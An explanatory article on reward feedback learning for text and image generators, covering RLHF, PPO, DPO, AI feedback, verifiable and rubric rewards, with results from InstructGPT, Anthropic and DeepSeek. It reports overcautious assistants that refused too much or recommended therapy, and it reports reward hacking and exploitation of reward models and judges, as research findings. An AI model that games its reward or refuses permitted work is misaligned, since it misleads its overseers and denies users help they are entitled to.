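# Reward feedback learning in text-to-image and language models: methods, reward models and reported gains

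## What is reward feedback learning?

Reward feedback learning is a way to train generative models, the AI systems that write text or make pictures. A separate network, the reward model, scores each output by predicting how much people would like it, and training adjusts the generator to produce higher-scoring outputs. OpenAI made the approach famous with ChatGPT, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and researchers have since applied it to image generators.

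Almost every generative model starts by imitating data. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, while an image generator learns to recover captioned pictures from noisy copies of them. Models trained only this way are capable but often unhelpful. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a language model trained only by imitation. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then produced text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included RLHF, answered in two sentences. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists common failures of image generators, including wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs and styles that most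 people dislike, and attributes them to training data that is noisy and unlike what users ask for.

In imitation learning, a model trains on someone else's text and gets a correction at every word. In reward training, the model produces its own answers and gets one score for each whole answer. A low score makes the model less likely to produce similar answers. This suits tasks where nobody can write down the rules for a good output but most people can tell which of two outputs is better. However, the score only approximates human judgment, so training can raise it without improving the outputs, a failure known as reward hacking.

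### A narrow and a broad sense

Xu and colleagues coined "Reward Feedback Learning" (ReFL) as the name of a single algorithm, which uses a reward model's gradient to update an image generator directly. Some later work uses the term in the same narrow sense. For example, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) lists Reward Feedback Learning as one alignment algorithm alongside direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against others generated for the same prompt.

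From here on, "reward feedback learning" refers to the whole family of methods, for both text and images, and "ReFL" refers to the 2023 algorithm. These methods share a basic approach. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the usual recipe for images, in which an external reward model scores the finished output and the generator trains to maximise the score. That description would fit RLHF equally well. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) derives ReFL as a special case of a general update rule for reward-trained image models.

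### How text and image models generate

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gave the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reply had a probability of 0.18. One pass through the network can compute this probability for any text, including text that the model did not write.

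A diffusion model instead learns to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to real images until only noise remains. To make a new image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, with the broad layout emerging before the detail. Each update is called a denoising step. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps per image, and the classic formulation uses hundreds. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed to move a noisy image towards a clean one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that both kinds of model are based on a learned velocity field that turns noise into data over time.

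Neither kind of image model can easily compute the probability of an image it has generated, because countless noisy paths could end in the same image and its probability depends on all of them. Xu and colleagues state that the models cannot yield likelihoods for their generations. Lai and colleagues say more exactly that a formula exists, but using it requires solving a differential equation and tracking how the field stretches or squeezes the space around the path. This takes a lot of computation for one image, and training through it is even harder.

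Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF work on language models, makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, which requires the probability of each answer. The probability of a finished image from a diffusion model is hard to compute, so image training needs a workaround. One option is to work with single denoising steps. A standard diffusion sampler adds a little fresh randomness at each step, so the move from one noisy image to the next has a simple probability, and the steps can be treated like tokens in text. Another option, used by ReFL, is to differentiate the reward. Pixel values vary smoothly and the reward model is itself a network, so its derivatives show how to change every pixel to raise the score, and the same calculation continues back into the generator. In a language model, drawing a token is a discrete choice, which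 breaks the chain of derivatives.

### From comparisons to a score

People are poor at giving consistent marks out of ten and rather better at choosing between two things. Reward models therefore usually learn from preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the better one. The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). It gives each output a score r and predicts

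P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, each has a predicted win rate of 50%. A's predicted win rate is 73% if it scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

To train the reward model, researchers minimise −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over the collected pairs. Lai and colleagues show that, for a single pair, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the error in the predicted probability. If the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, the predicted probability that it wins is 73% and the gradient's size is 0.27. If the winner's score is 1 lower, the gradient's size is 0.73. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for image generation,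 with images in place of text responses.

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 0.26 is meaningless on its own, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable. The model also hides disagreement between raters. If half of them strongly prefer an image and the other half strongly prefer its rival, the ideal difference between the two scores is zero, the same as if no rater had a preference.

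### The shared objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move would be to maximise its score and nothing else. Most methods add a brake:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an output, and π is the policy, the generator being trained, treated as a rule for choosing outputs. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the generator from before reward training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, observe that several seemingly different language-model methods, including DPO, try to solve this problem. Ouyang and colleagues state the same problem for text-to-image models.

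E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's own outputs, and it pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), again over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and log 2, or about 0.69, when the policy has dropped half of the reference model's outputs (by probability) and doubled the probability of the rest. The penalty grows large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. This matters because a reward model can easily misjudge material unlike anything in its training data.

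The weight β controls the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Suppose the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the better output becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the policy almost never produces the other. Lai and colleagues say that a small β raises reward but reduces variety and stability and makes reward hacking more likely, while a large β keeps the model safe but barely improves it. An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the optimal policy only reweights outputs the model could already produce.

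ReFL, as Xu and colleagues published it, instead mixes in some of the original imitation training to keep the generator from changing too much.

### Best-of-n

One way to use a reward model without training the generator is to sample n outputs for a prompt, score them, and keep the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 images per prompt before they turned to ReFL, but they objected to the computation required, since giving a user one image means generating 64.

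Best-of-n is a useful yardstick because its behaviour is predictable. If the chosen output is compared with one fresh draw from the same model, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chosen output has a win rate of n/(n+1) (80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64). Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate cannot exceed this value, and that ties between outputs can make it lower. They also show that log n − (n−1)/n, which many earlier papers had used as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound and sometimes a very loose one. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

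Those win rates assume that the same scorer picks the output and judges the comparison. If people judge instead, the win rate depends on how closely the scorer matches their judgments. Even so, best-of-n is hard to beat. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it won more often than KL-penalised reinforcement learning for the same drift from the reference model. A training method that cannot match best-of-n may still be worth using, mainly because it needs less computation to generate each output.

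### Win rate and Elo

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to another's. It means little unless the other model is named, and it can change considerably depending on how ties are counted. A model that wins 40 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20 has a win rate of 40% if only wins count, 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 67% if ties are excluded.

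Public leaderboards compare many models and usually report Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A model that leads another by D points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, applied to whole models instead of single outputs. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts one unit of Bradley-Terry strength to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

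| Elo gap | Bradley-Terry gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

A 50-point lead on a leaderboard is small, since the leader would still lose about three in seven comparisons. The starting level is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* centres its scale on 1500, and *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance work, sets its human baseline at 1000. In chess, ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which ranks image generators by user votes, avoids this dependence on order by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, as the text leaderboard Chatbot Arena (now Arena) does.

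### Three kinds of gain

When a paper reports that reward training improved a model, the improvement may be in the training reward, in the score on another benchmark, or in how often human judges prefer the model's outputs.

A higher training reward is the weakest evidence of the three, because training directly optimises the reward. An increase shows that the optimiser worked, but the outputs may not have improved.

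A gain on a separate benchmark is better evidence, provided that nobody trained on the benchmark and that it tracks something people care about. The second condition is often not met. Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by judging their outputs on 100 prompts from real users, then compared this ranking with automatic metrics. Openjourney came first in their ranking but fifth on FID, a long-standing metric that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.09 for FID and 0.60 for CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption. The team's own reward model, ImageReward, reproduced the human ranking exactly, but the comparison covered only six models, and the same researchers built the metric and judged the images.

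Win rates with human judges are the closest measure of what the reward represents, but they can diverge from benchmark scores in either direction. Lambert quotes a note from the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen language models, who found that DPO improved results with human judges but lowered benchmark scores. Lambert also describes models with large gains on AlpacaEval, where another language model is the judge, but no proportionate gain on Arena, where members of the public vote. Human votes have biases too, since Arena's voters often like longer answers, and models trained on average preferences tend to become wordier.

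## How did preference training begin in language models, and what did it gain?

Preference training came to language models from video games and simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a good reward function, but asking a person to score everything an agent did would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), they instead trained a network to predict people's choices and used its predictions as the reward.

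People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusted to assume that raters answered at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent trained using rewards from the latest reward model, and its attempts became new clips for people to compare.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function,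 from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

The method worked badly when the team collected all the comparisons at the start, because the reward model was trained only on the clumsy play of an untrained agent and could not evaluate later play. In Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### From copied summaries to better ones

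Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Labellers read four continuations of a book excerpt and chose the most cheerful or, in a separate task, the most descriptive. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The labellers judged only style, so the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

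Summarisation produced even higher win rates, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. After 60,000 labels, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The first three sentences of the source beat the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time, and narrowly beat the trained model. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a labeller who checks for copying can work quickly. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Still, the 96% win rate is mostly evidence about how the labellers worked. They agreed with the researchers on only 46% of these four-way choices, when guessing would give 25%.

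A year later, much of the same team tried again and supervised the labelling more closely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained labellers on example comparisons, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote what they understood from each without seeing the original post. In one check, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

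The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate such summaries, beat them 43% of the time. The human-written summaries were not an especially high standard, since they came from the Reddit users who had written the posts.

The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter models with and without feedback. After a correction for length, the larger feedback model still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model also favored longer summaries more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, and the reward model only 63%.

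The work took thousands of hours of labelling, and reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so the experiment does not show whether labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

OpenAI then moved from a single task to almost anything a customer might type. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website.

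Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts as demonstrations, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting supervised model also served as the reference model for the KL penalty.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking collects preference pairs efficiently, since four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model's loss for a prompt is the usual pairwise loss, averaged over all the prompt's pairs.

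When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same answer appeared in different pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this, and the network scored each answer only once. The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size because they had found that 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable in training.

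The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The policy generated an answer, the reward model scored it, and PPO updated the policy. The policy generated 256,000 answers over the whole run, about eight per prompt.

### How PPO turns a score into an update

The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, but the policy generates that answer one token at a time. PPO therefore uses a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the answer so far. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after a token, that token has a one-step advantage of 0.5, which suggests it was a good choice. In practice, PPO combines such differences over many tokens to get the advantage A. InstructGPT's value network started as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had found that the value network should not share parameters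 with the policy, because early updates to the value network could damage what the policy had already learned.

PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep track of how far it has gone, it computes a ratio for each token:

ratio = π_new(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far).

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. It changes with every batch, unlike the frozen reference model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the objective that PPO maximises, averaged over tokens:

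min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising that probability increases the objective for this batch only up to 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms allows the objective to correct an update that went the wrong way. If the probability of the token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, so raising the probability still increases the objective.

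Clipping removes the incentive to leave the range but does not prevent it, because an update for one token can shift the probabilities of others. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to trust region policy optimization, an older and more computationally demanding method that Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots. InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 answers into eight updates of 64. The new and old policies are identical at the first update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping can affect only the other seven.

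Clipping limits how far the model moves within a batch, but hundreds of small moves can still add up to a very different model, so a KL penalty limits the total. At each token, InstructGPT's training subtracted β · log(π(token) / π_ref(token)) from the reward, with β = 0.02. A token that had become twice as likely as under the supervised model reduced the reward by about 0.014. If all 100 tokens of an answer had doubled in probability, the penalty would be about 1.4, as much as the reward gap between two answers when the reward model gives the better one an 80% chance of winning. Of the values the team tried, β between about 0.01 and 0.02 produced the best ratings from labellers.

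Finally, the team added ordinary pretraining to each update, training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, with eight such examples for every answer it generated. This added the term γ · E[log π(z)] to the KL-penalised objective, where z is a piece of pretraining text and γ was 27.8. The team called this version PPO-ptx and used the name "InstructGPT" to refer to it.

For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining took. But it used a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network all at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls the procedure "complex and often unstable" and proposes DPO as a simpler replacement.

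### What InstructGPT gained

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

GPT-3 was a weak baseline, though, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers added examples of good behaviour to GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. The comparison with the supervised model is a better test of reward training, since both models had learned from demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73% of the time, so the reward stage added a good deal to imitation.

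The result held in two further checks. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models and might have favoured InstructGPT, but the win rates changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. New labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did. Both groups came from the same hiring companies, so this check does not show whether the public would agree.

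On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25% of the time and InstructGPT did so 69% of the time. The gain depended heavily on the prompt. With an added instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, GPT-3 scored 24% and InstructGPT 32%, partly because InstructGPT often declined to answer. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the information supplied, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

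When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction it did no better. When instructed to be biased and offensive, it was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 compared with 0.29. These results fit the way the team collected the data. While labelling for training, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the model learned to follow instructions. In the final evaluations, however, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers also found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

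### Losses on standard benchmarks

Reward training made the model worse at some things it could already do, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
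| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| QuAC (conversational questions) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered almost four-fifths of the loss on SQuAD and about two-thirds of the loss on translation. The HellaSwag score ended above its starting point. The DROP score hardly recovered, but most of its loss was already present in the supervised model, so learning from demonstrations probably caused much of it. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 35.3 to 27.8 under PPO and recovered to 33.3 with pretraining data mixed in, which suggests that part of the problem was working out what kind of answer the test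 required.

Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not eliminate the losses on SQuAD and DROP, even when the researchers raised its coefficient, β, to 100 times the normal value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward also dropped sharply. The penalty keeps the new model close to the old one on customers' prompts, but this does not ensure that the new model keeps its other skills.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported almost the opposite. RLHF lowered benchmark scores in small models but raised them in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, at least when the prompt contained no examples. Model size may partly explain the difference, but InstructGPT was larger still. The choice of tests probably matters more. Anthropic's tests included general knowledge and science questions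 but none of the reading or translation tests on which OpenAI saw its largest losses. HellaSwag was the only capability benchmark in both sets, and OpenAI's loss on it was small and fully repaired.

### Helpful and harmless assistants

Anthropic mainly wanted to build a chat assistant that would also refuse harmful requests. Crowdworkers talked to the models and saw two possible replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The two tasks produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

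Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Some early policies also became so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this caution to their own labelling. Workers always picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations kept getting worse and the data contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. As a result, a flat refusal was enough for a high score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Anthropic's later *Constitutional AI* (2022) turned to AI feedback for harmlessness.

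Like the Pong researchers, the team found that fresh comparisons helped. They retrained the reward model and policy roughly every week and sent the new policies back to the crowdworkers. To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, they trained policies on two datasets of equal size, one containing only early comparisons and the other mixing in replies from newer models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. They also preferred the best assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not reflect real use.

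### What the labellers could and could not judge

These win rates measure how often paid labellers preferred a model's answers while following the researchers' instructions. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 70% accuracy, close to the rate at which people agree with each other. However, most training comparisons had only one label, so careless mistakes cannot be distinguished from real differences in taste.

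The labellers were also not the users, so they had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, without knowing where the answer would appear. A small number of people supplied most of the judgments. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, and at one point about 20 workers accounted for some 80% of Anthropic's data. About 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, although Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups among the 19 labellers who answered a survey.

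People can strongly prefer a model's answers even if it does no better on a narrow task with a checkable result. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the largest InstructGPT model successfully removed offensive words from a sentence in 35.6% of attempts, compared with 38.5% for GPT-3, a difference small enough to be chance.

Factual accuracy was the hardest thing for labellers to reward. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. Its reward model had the same weakness. In one test question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a fluent explanation that wrongly gave the number of electors as 270 much higher than an admission of ignorance.

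## What has replaced human raters and PPO in language models?

InstructGPT used people to rank answers and PPO to update the model from the resulting scores. Developers have since found substitutes for both. Many systems replaced both together, but either can be replaced alone. PPO can train a model on an AI model's judgments, and human comparisons can train one without reinforcement learning. The feedback determines what the model learns to do, and the algorithm mostly determines how much computation and tuning the training takes.

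### Comparisons made by a model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles. The company's first assistant had learned to refuse too much, partly because of how crowdworkers labelled harmful conversations.

The team began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, four times per prompt. Next, the team trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first.

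The resulting model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two answers. One such principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers used the feedback model's probability for each option as the label, so a label could be 60% for A and 40% for B. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were usually nearly 0% or 100%. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

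This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison favoured the new assistant, though, because Anthropic told these evaluators to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive refusal, while the workers who had labelled the older training data had no such instruction. Some of the gain therefore came from a better instruction rather than a better rater. The method still has a practical advantage, since the team could rewrite a principle and regenerate the labels without hiring anyone to label again. With too much training, the policy began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and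 cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

### AI raters against human raters

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF, which Anthropic had not done. The Google team trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. It then used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. Because the order of two answers can affect which one a model chooses, the team asked PaLM 2 Large about every pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Human evaluators ranked the trained models' outputs.

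| Comparison (win rate of the first) | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. On prompts that tested harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the supervised model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than human labels alone.

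PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as people agree with each other. But the team measured this only on pairs where the human annotators had been highly confident, which are presumably easier. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7% of the time, yet a policy trained on its labels still beat the supervised model 68% of the time. Evidently, quite noisy labels can still train a better policy, provided that there are many of them and their errors are not all in the same direction.

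Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. They asked the small PaLM 2 to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training and used the average rating, weighted by the probability it gave to each number, as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, and to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small labeller 60% of the time. A likely reason for the second result is that a reward model trained on early outputs becomes less accurate as the policy changes, the same problem the Pong agent had. In the dialogue task, the rater and the initial policy were the same model, and the trained policy was still preferred to the initial one 66% of the time.

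These results cover short summaries and chat, where an off-the-shelf model could already judge about as well as a crowdworker, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that AI feedback replaces people's values with another model's approximation of them, so the policy can learn to score well by exploiting the judge's blind spots.

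### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no human rater because a rule or program can supply the reward, which is then called a verifiable reward. For example, a script can compare the final number in a maths answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code on test cases. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such rewards to train reasoning models at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The training set also included programming problems, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because they found it hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

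DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model with no demonstrations to imitate. Its only rewards were for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this training because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs.

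A rule-based reward is hard to game, but it covers only what the rule measures. For example, R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues add that if only the final answer counts, a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Most of what people ask an assistant for, such as advice or an explanation, also has no answer key.

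### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward breaks a judgment into a checklist. Lambert describes it as a later development of AI feedback, which began with pairwise choices and grew to cover tasks without verifiable answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate list of criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. A judging model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

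r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and "pitfalls", which are errors to avoid, 0.9. With only one criterion, a check against the right answer, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that does the arithmetic correctly but recommends all 780 could still meet the criteria for using the formula, using the patient's data and interpreting the test result. These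 have a combined weight of 2.0, so the answer would score 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. A judge asked for one overall mark might score it higher because the arithmetic is correct.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. The baseline was a judge that gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against physician-written criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

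The larger gain, on HealthBench, probably overstates the method's benefit because HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the 7% gain there is more independent evidence.

The best method showed the judge the rubric and asked for one overall mark from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to weigh the criteria instead of using the formula. The benefit therefore came from giving the judge something specific to look for. A further experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, shows how much each kind of help contributed.

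| What the judge saw besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone closed about two-thirds of the gap between the worst and best results. Rubrics added another four points, but only when their author had a good answer to work from. The finer details of rubric design mattered less. Leaving pitfalls out of the rubrics did not change the score. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for the specific prompt.

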